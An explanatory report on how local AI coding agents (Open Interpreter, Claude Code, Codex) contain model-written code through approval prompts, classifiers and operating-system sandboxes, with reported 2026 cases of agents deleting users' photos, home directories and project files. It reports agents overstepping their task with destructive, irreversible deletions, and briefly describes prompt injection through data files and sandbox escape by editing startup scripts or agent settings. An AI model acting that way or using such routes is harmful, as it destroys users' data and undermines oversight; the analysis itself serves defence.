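OpenAI set the network rules for each of its products. The original 2023 version of Open Interpreter, written in Python, had no such rules by default, so the code it ran could use the laptop's own internet connection and anything else the user's account could reach. The 2026 rewrite in Rust runs commands in a sandbox.

### From the model's reply to a running program

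The model ran code through a function called `exec()` in the README, the software's introductory document, and `execute` in the code. Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and code, hosts a copy of the definition from version 0.1.14. The model could write Python, R, JavaScript or HTML, or give the computer instructions directly in shell commands, PowerShell (mainly for Windows) or AppleScript (for Macs). The function had fields only for the language and the code, with none for setting a time limit or restricting access to one folder.

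The definition also contained a short description for the model, in which the developers wrote that the function "Executes code on the user's machine" and emphasized that this meant the user's local environment. They probably wanted to keep the model from replying, as chatbots often do, that it had no access to local files.

Some models couldn't produce structured function calls, so Open Interpreter instructed them to write code in a Markdown code block, which sets code apart from ordinary text. The tool then extracted the code and ran it. As a result, almost any model that could write code could operate the tool.

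OS-Copilot, another open-source project, reused the part of Open Interpreter that runs Python and credits it in a comment. OS-Copilot's *Source code for oscopilot.environments.py_jupyter_env* therefore gives a good idea of the mechanism, though its developers may have changed some details:

1. The tool starts a Jupyter process, the same kind that runs Python in ChatGPT's container. It uses the Python installation already on the user's computer and gives the process a copy of the user's environment variables. These are settings that programs pass on to the programs they start, and they often include passwords and access keys.
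2. Before running the model's code, the tool inserts a line that prints the line number ahead of each step, so that the terminal can highlight the line now running. If this fails, the tool runs the code unchanged.
3. While the code runs, the tool collects the printed text, images and error messages for the model.
4. The tool stops collecting when the Jupyter process reports that it is idle. There is no timer.

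For other languages, OS-Copilot's *Source code for oscopilot.environments.subprocess_env* shows a simpler method. The file doesn't credit Open Interpreter, but it has the same structure and probably the same origin. The tool starts the language's own program, such as a shell, and sends it the code as if somebody had typed it. A shell doesn't signal when the code has finished, so the tool adds a marker to the code and waits for it to appear in the output. If the shell has exited, the tool starts a new one and tries again, up to three times.

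Open Interpreter's Python process worked much like Code Interpreter's. In both tools, a table loaded in one step was still in memory for the next. OpenAI isolated its process with gVisor, a virtual machine and a blocked network, while Open Interpreter ran its process without any isolation.

### What the process inherited

An operating system decides what a program may do mainly by checking which user started it. If Anna started Open Interpreter from a terminal, both it and the programs it launched to run code had her permissions, so it didn't need to request special ones.

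The code could read, change or delete anything the user could, including personal files such as photos and tax returns that had nothing to do with the request. When Willison tried Open Interpreter in 2024, he asked it to find the largest files on his desktop, and it returned a list headed by a 4 GB screen recording. ChatGPT couldn't have done this from its container.

The code could also use the user's saved credentials. Besides those in environment variables, many programs keep login details in ordinary files in the user's home folder. The developers treated this access as a feature. Their documentation explains that users can log in to a service before the model starts working, because the model's code runs in the same Python process. The sample code enters a key for Replicate, a service that runs AI models, and then asks the model to generate an image there. The model's code can use the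 key without the key appearing in the conversation, but nothing stops the code from printing it, which would add it to the conversation.

Open Interpreter could also use programs installed on the user's machine. The README suggests using it to control a Chrome browser and edit videos. In 2024 the developers added modules for a Mac's own applications, which Open Interpreter's *Releases* lists as calendar, contacts, browser, mail and SMS. A program with access to the mail application can send messages in the user's name, which access to files alone would not allow. A later experimental mode let the model view screenshots and operate the mouse and keyboard. Chan notes in *Open Interpreter Review 2026* that users had to give their terminal application permission to record the screen.

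Because the code ran on Anna's laptop, it could also reach other machines on her network. Home printers, storage drives and company databases often accept connections only from computers on the same network, on the assumption that anyone on it belongs there. Code in OpenAI's data centre could not have reached them even with full internet access.

Finally, the code could run with no time limit. This was useful for a calculation that took all night, but a program stuck in a loop would also run until someone stopped it.

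Unless Anna started the tool as an administrator, its code couldn't normally alter the operating system or open other users' files. These limits didn't help her much, because they were designed to protect users from each other and the system from its users, while most of what she would hate to lose belonged to her own account.

### ChatGPT's restrictions as a sales argument

In the README for the first release, the developers praised ChatGPT's Code Interpreter as "a fantastic opportunity" but called it "hosted, closed-source, and heavily restricted". They listed restrictions including blocked internet access, a limited set of packages, caps on file size and running time, and the deletion of files when the session ended. They wrote that Open Interpreter "overcomes these limitations by running on your local environment".

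Open Interpreter's sample requests included adding subtitles to every video in a folder and then making the subtitles bigger. A ChatGPT user would have had to upload each video, if it was small enough, and download the results after each request.

But the list mixes cost controls, such as the upload cap, with the internet block, which protected users' data and other people's websites. It also leaves out the container's greatest benefit to users, which was that its code could not touch their own computers. The developers warned about data loss and security risks under a separate heading further down, but a reader who compared the products by the list alone would have seen only gains from running the code locally.

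Keeping files after the session has a cost too. On a laptop, a file that the code ruins may be the original.

Chan calls the lack of an isolation layer in version 0.4.3, the last widely used release of the Python version, "both the point and the risk". That seems right, because the same inherited permissions let the tool subtitle a folder of videos or delete them.

### Hosted and local models

Users also had to choose a model. Open Interpreter's *Introduction* to this choice described hosted models as faster and more capable but not free, and local models as private and free but often less capable. It recommended starting with a hosted model.

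With a hosted model, according to Open Interpreter's *FAQ*, the tool sends the vendor the user's messages and any custom instructions. It also sends whatever the code prints. To answer Willison's short question about his desktop, OpenAI's model had to receive the names and sizes of his files. The approval prompt shows the code before it runs, but a user can't easily tell in advance what a program will print, so the prompt gives only a rough idea of what the vendor will receive.

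With a local model, the developers wrote, messages and personal information don't leave the computer, though the model's code can still use the internet.

Open Interpreter also sent usage statistics to its developers by default, whichever model the user picked. It recorded its version, when a chat started, which mode it was in and what errors occurred, and stored the data with PostHog, an analytics service. The developers said they didn't collect user names, file names or environment variables. However, according to the FAQ, error reports include the exception string, the short message that Python produces when something fails. These messages often contain file names, for example when a program can't find a file, so some file names probably got through unless the developers filtered the messages. Users could turn the reports off with the option `--disable_telemetry` or by choosing local mode.

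The private option worked less well, partly because the developers had set low limits on how much text a local model handled at once. Open Interpreter's local mode allowed 3,000 tokens of conversation and 1,000 tokens per reply (a token is usually a little shorter than a word). The developers set these limits to save memory, and users could raise both. Chan warned that the default makes models lose track of tasks with several steps, which is plausible because a long error message could fill much of that space.

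The size of the model also mattered. Chan found that models with about 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model, were good enough to rename a batch of files but made too many errors on anything more complicated, and recommended at least 14 billion. Chan estimated that a 13-billion-parameter version of Code Llama needs about 12 GB of graphics memory and a 33-billion-parameter model about 20 GB, more than most laptops have. These judgements rest partly on reports from other users, and several of the models were old by 2026, so newer ones of the same size may do better.

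Choosing a local model could also make the tool more dangerous. In their safety documentation, Open Interpreter's developers called running model-written code on one's own computer "inherently risky" and named the model's safety training as one of the main protections. They wrote that GPT-4 refuses to run `rm -rf /`, a command that tries to delete every file on the computer, but that local models like Mistral have little or no safety training. A user who switched to a small local model for privacy therefore got one that made more mistakes and refused fewer dangerous commands, with the same access to files.

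GPT-4's refusals are weak protection. A model that recognises the best-known destructive command may still write a Python program that empties the wrong folder, because the program doesn't look malicious.

### Other code interpreters of 2023

Open Interpreter was one of several tools that imitated or extended Code Interpreter that summer, and they differed in where they ran the code.

| Tool | Where the code ran | Internet access | Protection for the user's computer |
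|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT with Code Interpreter | OpenAI's container | No | The code ran elsewhere |
| ChatGPT with E2B's plugin | E2B's cloud machines | Yes | The code ran elsewhere |
| CodeInterpreterAPI | CodeBox, which could run on the developer's computer | Yes | A sandbox, according to its developer |
| Local-Code-Interpreter | The user's computer | Yes | None, unless the user set it up |
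| Open Interpreter | The user's computer | Yes | An approval prompt |

Local-Code-Interpreter is the tool most similar to Open Interpreter. According to *Local-Code-Interpreter*, its entry in the open-source software directory Ecosyste.ms, its developer created the project on 18 August 2023, twelve days before Killian announced Open Interpreter on Hacker News. It used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 to run code in a Jupyter process on the user's own device, without limits on file size.

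In the README, the developer advertised "enhanced data security" because less data would travel over the internet, but also warned that running AI-generated code on one's own device without reviewing it "is not safe" and suggested using a virtual machine. The warning concerned possible harm to the computer rather than who sees the data, so it didn't contradict the security claim. That claim still needs a qualification, because the model ran on the servers of OpenAI or Microsoft's Azure.

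CodeInterpreterAPI was meant for programmers who wanted to build something like Code Interpreter into their own software. PyPI's *Code Interpreter API* describes it as an unofficial version of Code Interpreter built with LangChain, a library for connecting language models to other programs. Its CodeBox component ran the Python code, and everything except the model could run on the programmer's own computer. The developer called CodeBox sandboxed but did not explain how it separated the code from the rest of the computer when run locally, so its protection is hard to judge.

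CodeInterpreterAPI's demonstration request was for a chart of bitcoin's price in 2023 so far, and Open Interpreter's was for a chart of two stock prices. Both charts need current data from the internet, which the developers evidently thought was one of the main things ChatGPT's users were missing.

E2B's plugin provided internet access without local execution. E2B was still looking for testers when Tizkova announced the plugin on 1 August 2023.

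Open Interpreter's developers had combined the question of where code runs with the question of whether it has internet access and a free choice of packages. Running code locally provided both, but E2B's plugin shows that a cloud sandbox could too. Code had to run on the user's machine only when it needed the user's own files, applications or local network.

Users of E2B's cloud sandbox had to trust E2B as well as OpenAI, and the sandbox's open connection left their data less protected than in OpenAI's container.

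Open Interpreter itself could switch to such a sandbox. Its *Custom Languages* explains how to replace local Python with a version that runs on E2B's machines. The replacement needs only a name for the model to see and operations to run code, stop it, and shut everything down. The rest of the tool stays the same. In the sample, each piece of code starts without the previous one's tables and variables. The developers also had to tell the model to print its results, because E2B didn't display them automatically as Jupyter does. Losing access to local files is a much bigger drawback, because that access was the main reason to install Open Interpreter.

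### One job in both systems

Suppose Anna has a 300 MB file of sales in several currencies, stored as plain text in a project folder. She wants to add today's exchange rates, convert each sale to euros and save the result in the same folder.

In ChatGPT in 2023, the job fails before the model generates any code because the file is three times the upload limit. (The lower cap for spreadsheets in 2026 would probably stop it too.) Anna can get around the upload limit by compressing the file, since text tables usually shrink a lot, and asking ChatGPT to unpack it in the container.

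Next the model writes a line of Python to download the rates, which fails because OpenAI has blocked outbound network access. Rewording the request won't help, so Anna has to find the rates herself and upload them as a second file or paste them into the chat.

The conversion should then succeed. Adding a rate to each sale is a simple lookup, which takes well under 120 seconds even for millions of rows. Memory may be a tighter limit, because a table can take up several times more space in memory than on disk, and the container had only 1 GB in June 2024. If the program crashes, the model can rewrite it to handle the file in smaller pieces.

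The code can't save the result in Anna's project folder, because the container has no connection to her laptop. It saves the file in `/mnt/data`, and she downloads it and moves it to the folder herself. She has also had to compress a file, look up the rates, and upload both, so the model has saved her only the programming.

With Open Interpreter and GPT-4, she types one request that names the folder. Assuming she approves each step, the job might go like this:

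1. The model generates code that lists the folder and prints the first few rows of the sales file, so that it can see what the columns are called. The file stays on the laptop, but the names of everything in the folder and a handful of sales, perhaps with customers' names, go to OpenAI.
2. The model generates code that downloads the rates. The website receives an ordinary request from Anna's home or office connection.
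3. If the laptop lacks a package for handling tables, the model generates a command to install one. The package comes from the public catalogue and runs with all of Anna's permissions. The installation may also replace a version that another of her projects depends on.
4. The model generates code that converts the sales and saves the result. If it reuses the name of the original file, it overwrites the only copy of the original data.

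None of these steps requires an attack or a serious mistake, and most of the time Anna would have a correct file in the right folder within a few minutes. She would have good reason to prefer this to the first version.

The code only had to read one file, contact one website, perhaps install one package, and save one new file. But at any point it could also have opened her photos, used her saved passwords, contacted any other website or connected to the office database. A tampered package in step 3 would have had the same access. So would code that the model wrote after reading a hidden instruction in the sales file, for example in a customer comment field.

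Code running on E2B's machines could have downloaded the rates without any risk to Anna's laptop, but someone would still have had to copy the sales file to E2B and bring the result back. To do the whole job on her laptop with no more access than it needed, Open Interpreter would have had to limit the code to one folder and one website, but by default the Python version limited neither.

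## Approval prompts and sandboxes on the user's machine

By default, the Python version of Open Interpreter relied on its user to catch dangerous code. It showed each piece of code in the terminal and waited for the user to approve or reject it. Open Interpreter's developers called this "a simple measure that can prevent a lot of accidents". That is fair for a short command with an obvious effect. For example, if Anna asks for a tidier desktop and sees a command that would delete her Documents folder, she can reject it.

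But an approval prompt doesn't restrict what the code can do. Once Anna approves a program, it runs with the same permissions it would have had without the prompt, so she has to spot any problem by reading the code first. Many people use these tools because they can't program, so they can't check the code either. In Anna's currency job, code that overwrites her original sales file might differ from correct code by one file name, which an experienced programmer could miss too. Package installation is even harder to judge, because the prompt shows one short command while the package may contain thousands of lines that neither Anna nor the model has read.

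The `--auto-run` option removes the approval prompt. Open Interpreter then runs each piece of code as soon as the model generates it, so a job with thirty steps can finish while the user is away. Unless the user has set up other protection, the only remaining safeguard is the model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

### How often users say yes

The best figures on how people answer these prompts come from Anthropic, whose coding agent, Claude Code, runs commands on the user's computer. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's prompts, and the later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97%. Neither post specifies which users Anthropic counted or over what period, so the difference may not mean much.

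Most commands are harmless and a careful user would accept nearly all of them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people approve by habit. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting a task, compared with 3% of individual commands. This is weak evidence of habitual approval, because people often reject a plan when they prefer a different approach.

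Anthropic also ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research vendor, did coding work in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the answer. Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

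The testers had none of their own files at stake, and someone protecting a real project might read more carefully. Those who reached 50 prompts may have worked differently from those who didn't. Anthropic was also using the results to promote a replacement for the prompts. But even if real users caught dangerous commands at three times the testers' rate, they would miss more than half of them.

Many Claude Code users have also set it to prompt them less often. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. A common kind of rule allows any command that starts with `python`, which in effect allows everything, because a Python program can do whatever the user can. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission prompts.

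Even a user who reads every prompt may misjudge what approving one allows. In manual mode, Claude Code asks before its file tools read or write outside the folder where the user started it. But Anthropic warns that this boundary is only a prompt, so an approved shell command can still write anywhere the user's account can.

### Automatic reviewers

Anthropic responded by no longer asking users to approve most actions. From 14 August 2026, "auto mode" was the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, and in October it announced the same default for most of its Claude apps. In auto mode, a second model, called a classifier, decides whether each risky action may go ahead.

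In the design that Anthropic first described, reading files and editing files inside the project needed no review. Other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, went through these steps:

1. The classifier makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with instructions to block if in doubt.
2. If it flags the action, it examines the same material again, this time reasoning at length. This clears most false alarms.
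3. If it still objects, Claude receives the refusal and looks for a safer way to do the job.
4. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the tool goes back to asking the user.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the proposed actions. Anthropic removes Claude's explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision. Anthropic also removes the contents of files and web pages, where an attacker might have hidden instructions.

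The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the 1,053 testers saw. Anthropic's figures imply that 110 of the commands, about a tenth, got past both the tester and the classifier.

In an earlier, harder test, Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which Claude had tried to do more than the user wanted, and the classifier let 17% of them through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to a project's code) hasn't necessarily agreed to let Claude overwrite the project's history. Anthropic concluded that auto mode is a large improvement for people who skip all prompts, but "arguably a regression" for people who review every action carefully.

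Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged between May and June 2026. Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This is weaker evidence about cause than the experiment, because a model graded the sessions and people who choose auto mode may do different work.

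### Safe mode and containers in the Python version

Open Interpreter's developers offered a few optional protections beyond the approval prompt. Open Interpreter's *Safe Mode* describes an experimental feature that was off by default and needed extra software. The feature disabled auto-run and checked the model's code with Semgrep, a program that searches source code for known kinds of security flaws. Depending on the setting, the scan ran automatically or only after the user agreed to it in another prompt.

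A scanner of this kind is poorly suited to catching most of the accidents a local tool can cause, because it looks mainly for flaws that an attacker could exploit. A program that overwrites Anna's sales file may contain no such flaws.

The developers also suggested scanning packages with GuardDog, which looks for malicious ones, before installing them. The user did this by adding an instruction to the system prompt. The tool did not enforce the scan, so it ran only if the model followed the instruction, and small local models were most likely to skip it.

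A container gave firmer protection. Users could run all of Open Interpreter inside Docker, software for running containers on one's own computer, and its developers called isolation "by far the safest way" to use the tool. Code inside the container couldn't reach the rest of the computer, including the folder of videos the user wanted subtitled, unless the user shared that folder with the container. Open Interpreter's *Docker* still described Docker support as experimental and warned that the program might not work as expected in a container.

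Users could easily overlook that only Python code went to E2B's cloud machines, while shell commands and JavaScript still ran on their own computers. The model chose the language for each step, so one job could run its Python safely in the cloud and then delete local files with a shell command.

### The two controls in Codex

Operating systems can restrict a local program without putting it in a container. OpenAI's Codex command-line agent, first released in 2025, uses this ability by default. Like Open Interpreter, Codex is open source, runs in a terminal, and executes model-written commands on the user's computer.

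OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* separates two controls that Open Interpreter's Python version had rolled into one. The sandbox mode sets what commands can technically do, and the approval policy sets when Codex must ask. There are three common sandbox modes:

| Sandbox mode | What Codex can do without asking |
|---|---|
| `read-only` | Read files |
| `workspace-write` | Read files, and edit files and run commands in the project folder, with no network access |
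| `danger-full-access` | Anything the user's account can do |

Codex's main approval policies are `untrusted`, `on-request` and `never`. Under `untrusted`, it asks before running any command except the read-only operations it treats as safe. Under `on-request`, it works freely inside the sandbox and asks when it needs to go outside it. Under `never`, it doesn't ask.

In Codex, a user who chooses `workspace-write` and `never` gets an agent that doesn't ask for approval but still can't write outside the project folder. Turning off the prompts in Open Interpreter with `--auto-run` left no such protection. Codex drops both protections only if the user chooses full access or starts it with `--dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox` or its shorter alias, `--yolo`.

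OpenAI argues in *Sandbox* that a sandbox reduces approval fatigue because Codex doesn't have to ask about every low-risk command. The remaining prompts are also more informative, since each one means the agent is trying to cross a boundary. But Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but "high-maintenance", because users have to configure each new capability, and any job that needs the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation. Claude Code also has a sandbox for shell commands, but users must turn it on.

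Codex recommends a mode based partly on whether the folder is under version control, meaning that a tool such as Git keeps a history of changes. If it is, Codex recommends `workspace-write` with `on-request`. Otherwise it recommends `read-only`, presumably because the user could not easily undo a bad edit.

Codex keeps a few folders read-only even in a writable project. One is `.git`, where Git stores the project's history. Without this protection, a command could destroy both a file and the history needed to recover it. Another is `.codex`, which can hold the agent's settings. If commands could edit those settings, the agent might loosen its own restrictions for later sessions.

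By default, Codex has more freedom to read files than to write them. It can read files outside the project, but users can add rules that make particular files unreadable, such as those containing saved passwords. Whatever a command prints still goes to OpenAI, because the network block applies to the commands, not to Codex's own connection to the model.

### How each operating system enforces the limits

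Codex relies on the operating system to enforce the rules, so they hold whatever the model writes. They also cover any program that a command starts, including anything a package installer launches.

macOS includes a sandboxing system called Seatbelt. Codex starts each command through a Mac program called `sandbox-exec` and passes it a profile, a list of rules that corresponds to the chosen mode. If the command tries to save a file outside the permitted folders, macOS refuses and the command gets an error.

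On Linux, Codex uses Bubblewrap to give the command its own view of the file system, in which most folders can be read-only, and seccomp to restrict its system calls. OpenAI advises users to install Bubblewrap. Without it, Codex falls back on a bundled helper, which fails on systems that restrict a kernel feature it needs. Codex then shows a warning when it starts.

On Windows, users can get the Linux sandbox by running Codex inside Windows Subsystem for Linux 2 (WSL2), which runs Linux within Windows. Codex also has a native Windows sandbox, with settings named "unelevated" and "elevated", the Windows terms for running without and with administrator rights.

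Users can test these restrictions with the command `codex sandbox`, which runs any program they choose under them. On a Mac, it can also list what the system refused.

### Network access

Commands in `workspace-write` mode have no network access by default. Under the `on-request` policy, Codex asks the user when a command needs it.

Users can also turn on network access in the settings, but this alone gives commands unrestricted outbound access. To limit commands to certain websites, users must also turn on a separate proxy, which checks each request against a list of permitted domains. The proxy also blocks private addresses by default, which would keep a command from reaching an office database. Turning on the proxy alone has no effect because the network is still off.

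The proxy checks whether a permitted hostname leads to a public address, since an attacker could point the hostname at a machine inside the user's network. OpenAI says this check reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it, and advises anyone worried about such attacks to add controls outside Codex.

Anthropic argues that its own sandbox needs to limit both file and network access. Without network limits, a hijacked agent could send away the user's SSH keys, which are files used to log in to other computers. Without file limits, it could escape the sandbox and gain network access, for instance by editing a script that the user's terminal runs outside the sandbox at startup.

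Codex can search the web even when its commands have no network access. By default, the search tool returns results from an index that OpenAI maintains and doesn't fetch live pages, which reduces the chance that Codex reads a page where somebody has just planted hidden instructions. The `--yolo` flag changes the default to live results.

OpenAI is stricter with its own staff than with its customers. It says it doesn't run Codex with open-ended outbound access, and the configuration it published for internal use leaves out `danger-full-access`. It allows the destinations it expects, blocks others, and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. The configuration also sends approval requests to a reviewing agent instead of the user. Unlike Anthropic's classifier, this agent reviews only actions that would leave the sandbox or otherwise need approval. It looks for attempts to steal data, searches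 for passwords, destructive actions, and lasting damage to security. If the review fails or takes too long, the action doesn't run.

### Anna's sales file in Codex

If Anna starts Codex in her sales folder, which isn't under version control, it recommends `read-only`. She changes this to `workspace-write`, because she wants it to save a file, and keeps the `on-request` policy. The job might then go as follows:

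1. Codex lists the folder and prints a few rows of the sales file without asking. As in Open Interpreter, these rows go to OpenAI.
2. The model generates code to download the exchange rates. This needs the network, so Codex asks Anna, and she agrees.
3. If a package is missing, Codex asks again, because it has to download one. Anna can't tell whether the package is safe, and the command she approves may run with fewer restrictions than usual.
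4. Codex converts the sales and saves the result without asking.

She has answered at most two questions, whereas Open Interpreter would have asked about every step. During the conversion, a faulty program couldn't delete her photos or contact a stranger's server, but it could overwrite the original sales file, which is in the folder she made writable. Version control would let her recover the file if she had saved a version first.

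### Open Interpreter's rewrite

By June 2026, Open Interpreter's developers had replaced their Python program with one written in the Rust programming language and built on Codex. GitPedia's *Openinterpreter*, an automated copy of the project's GitHub page, describes it as "the new Rust version" and a fork of Codex, meaning a copy of its code that other people develop separately. Volunteers maintain the original Python program as a separate fork under the GitHub account endolith.

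Open Interpreter imitated an OpenAI product in 2023, but its Rust version contains OpenAI's own code and uses its approach to containment. The developers list native sandboxing on macOS, Linux and Windows among its features. It also has Codex's three sandbox modes and approval policies, according to Real Python's article on Open Interpreter, and the same `--yolo` flag, which turns off both the sandbox and the approval prompts.

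The sandbox appears to be on by default. An article on GitCode, a Chinese code-hosting site, reproduces sample settings from the project's configuration guide. They include `workspace-write` and `on-request`, the combination that Codex recommends for version-controlled folders. According to the article, settings stored in a project that the user has marked as trusted override the user's personal settings, so someone who trusts a downloaded project too quickly may end up with weaker limits than they had chosen.

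The tool's purpose has also changed. Its developers now describe it as a coding agent for low-cost models such as DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen, and it can imitate the programs that run other agents, including Claude Code, to get better results from each model. People can download many of these models. The Python version's developers had warned that such models often had little safety training, so a sandbox that works regardless of the model suits them better than relying on the model to refuse. The project also offers a desktop app for work across files, browser tabs and spreadsheets.

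### Local execution from OpenAI

OpenAI now distributes Codex, the kind of tool that outsiders had to build in 2023. Codex comes as a command-line program, a desktop app and an add-on for code editors, all of which run commands on the user's machine. Mac and Linux users can install the command-line version with a single command that downloads it from ChatGPT's website.

ChatGPT Work can also run code on the user's own computer through the desktop app, but its limits are less clear. OpenAI's sandbox guide covers the Codex app, the editor add-on and the command-line program but doesn't mention Work. Work may use the same sandbox, but some settings may not carry over.

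### A sandbox on the laptop and a container at OpenAI

Codex's sandbox and ChatGPT's container both restrict model-written code, but they protect different things. The table compares Codex's usual `workspace-write` mode with ordinary ChatGPT as of August 2026:

| What is at risk | Codex's sandbox on a laptop | ChatGPT's container |
|---|---|---|
| Files in the project folder | Code can change or delete them | Code can change only the uploaded copies |
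| Other files on the computer | Code can read them by default, but not change them | Out of reach |
| Saved passwords | Readable unless the user blocks them | Out of reach |
| Office or home network | Out of reach while the network is off | Out of reach |
| Data that code could send to outsiders | Network off by default | Network off |
| The kernel that handles the code's system calls | The laptop's own | gVisor's substitute, on OpenAI's computers |
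| Who can remove the limits | The user, with one flag | OpenAI |

The main advantage of ChatGPT's container is that it runs on OpenAI's machines rather than the user's. OpenAI has also added a virtual machine as a further barrier to code that breaks out of the container. Code that broke out of Codex's sandbox would be on the user's laptop, with the user's files and passwords. On a Mac or Linux laptop, any system calls the sandbox doesn't block also go to the laptop's real kernel, so a kernel bug matters more than it would behind gVisor.

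In return, the local sandbox lets the code work directly in Anna's sales folder, and she accepts that it can damage anything there.

Some users run Codex inside a Docker container on their own machine. If Docker blocks the operations that Codex needs to build its Linux sandbox, OpenAI suggests turning that sandbox off and relying on the container instead. It recommends this only for projects the user trusts. A malicious project could still send out anything inside the container, including the credentials Codex uses to log in to OpenAI.

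## Deleted files and hostile instructions: what has gone wrong and what tests show

Several people who let AI agents work directly on their computers in 2026 reported that the agents had deleted their files. The three cases described here involve Anthropic's Claude Code and Claude Cowork, not Open Interpreter. But the Python version of Open Interpreter gave model-written code the same kind of access to the user's files, so similar mistakes could have happened there. All three accounts come from the users, and no outsider seems to have examined the computers. The accounts don't show how often this happens, because people rarely post about an agent that deleted nothing.

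### A family's photos

In February, the venture capitalist Nick Davidov asked Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general computer work, to organise his wife's desktop. According to dev.ua's *A man asked Claude Cowork to tidy up his wife's files*, the agent asked to delete some files it had identified as temporary Microsoft Office files, and Davidov agreed. It then deleted a folder of photos his wife had taken over 15 years. NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack* puts the number of photos at more than 15,000.

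Landymore, in *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to “Organize” Wife’s PC*, quotes the agent's explanation from a screenshot. The agent said a script had run `rm -rf`, which deletes a folder and everything in it without asking, on what should have been a separate, empty folder but was the existing photo folder. The standard command `rmdir` deletes only empty folders, so it would have stopped with an error and left the photos in place. The agent's explanation is weaker evidence than a log of the commands, since a model can be wrong about its own mistakes.

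Files deleted from the terminal don't go to the Trash, and Davidov couldn't find the photos in iCloud, Apple's online storage, either. Apple support told him about a feature that restores files from an earlier point, and he got the photos back.

It is unclear what Davidov saw when he gave permission. If the prompt mentioned only temporary Office files, he approved a description that did not match what the code did. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441* presents the whole case as his allegation.

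### A developer's home directory

The developer Sebastien Guillemot was tired of agents filling his disk with temporary files, so he asked Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, for a system that would give each agent its own part of `/tmp`, the folder for temporary files, and empty it later. Guillemot (2026) described the exchange in *Bad news*, a thread he posted on X on 26 August, which a newsletter archive reproduces. Fable wrote a script to detect which agents were still running. When he replied that it felt over-complicated, Fable started an unrequested adversarial review of its own design.

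The review triggered Anthropic's safety classifier twice, and the session switched from Fable to Opus 5 and then to Opus 4.8, an older model. Opus 4.8 correctly pointed out that a symbolic link (a pointer to a file or folder somewhere else) could lead the cleanup script out of `/tmp` and make it delete whatever the link pointed to. The model therefore wrote a "safe" script that was supposed to delete only things inside `/tmp`. To test it, the model told the script to delete Guillemot's home directory, the folder that holds a user's files, expecting the script to block the deletion.

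The home directory, which held about 700 GB, was deleted. Guillemot says only that the script didn't work. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, the script correctly identified the home directory as dangerous, but a later cleanup step deleted it. The test and the cleanup step used the same variable name, so the cleanup step targeted the home directory.

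In either version, the worst decision was to test a deletion script on an important folder. An empty folder created for the test would have revealed the same bug. Guillemot noticed and stopped the process too late, but he recovered most of his data from GitHub, session logs and other scattered copies, using Codex to piece the fragments together.

Tom's Hardware suggests that the switch to a weaker model contributed, because Fable is better at coding and might have caught the reused name. That is plausible, but nobody has reported running the same task with Fable. The classifier changed which model wrote the next command but did not limit what that command could delete. Neither account gives the permission mode.

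### 48,218 project files

In September, a developer whom Claude Code addressed as Craig posted on Reddit about a larger accident. He had given the agent eleven repair jobs on software for analysing historical stock-options data. According to TechRadar's *I broke something*, he told it to make copies, repair and test those, and leave the working files alone. Ten jobs went well. The eleventh was to rebuild a "mirror", a copy of the project for testing.

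The project's own script couldn't refresh the mirror in place, so Claude Code wrote another script to delete the old mirror. The old mirror contained 7,332 ordinary files and 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that point to another location. These junctions pointed to the live project. The script followed them and deleted 55,550 files in 103 seconds, including 48,218 from the live project.

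Claude Code's script included a precaution, but two articles describe its gap differently. *AI dostala přístup k počítači*, a Czech article on volny.centrum.cz, reports that the script was supposed to avoid following symbolic links, but Windows junctions are a different type of link. TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* reports that the script protected the linked folders themselves but not the folders nested inside them. The developer has since deleted his post, so it is hard to tell which version is right.

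The script also destroyed the file contents and history stored in the project's local Git repository. Git still listed 7,221 file paths but could not restore any of the files. The developer admitted that he hadn't been using GitHub properly, so he apparently had no complete copy elsewhere. DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka, bir geliştiricinin tüm çalışmasını sildi* notes that nobody gave a definite account of how much he recovered. None of the reports states which permission mode he used.

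Craig had told the agent not to touch the working files. The model probably wasn't disregarding him, since it wrote a precaution against this kind of problem. But an instruction only affects the code the model writes, and can't stop that code if it has a bug.

### Which safeguards would have helped

No single setting would have prevented all three losses, apart from keeping the agent away from the originals:

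| Safeguard | Photos | Home directory | Project files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval prompt | Davidov approved a deletion, but the agent deleted the wrong thing | Unlikely to help, since the bug was inside a test | Unlikely to help, since the user would have had to know how the script treated junctions |
| Operating-system sandbox that limits writing to one folder | Probably no help, because organising the photos was part of the job | Would have prevented the loss, unless the permitted folder was the home directory itself | Would have helped only if the live files were outside the permitted folder |
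| Container holding only copies | Would have prevented the loss | Would have prevented the loss during testing | Would have prevented the loss |
| Recent backup that the agent can't reach | Would have restored the photos | Would have restored nearly everything | Would have restored nearly everything |

The deletion of Guillemot's home directory is the strongest case for a sandbox. The model had no good reason to write anywhere except `/tmp` and perhaps a project folder, so the operating system could have blocked the deletion whichever variable the script used.

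Codex users had similar accidents. In July, Willison (2026) quoted Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI on "a handful of reports" that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. This happened most often when users had turned on full access, without the sandbox or automatic review. The model tried to set the `HOME` variable, which holds the location of the home directory, to a temporary folder, and then deleted the real home directory by mistake.

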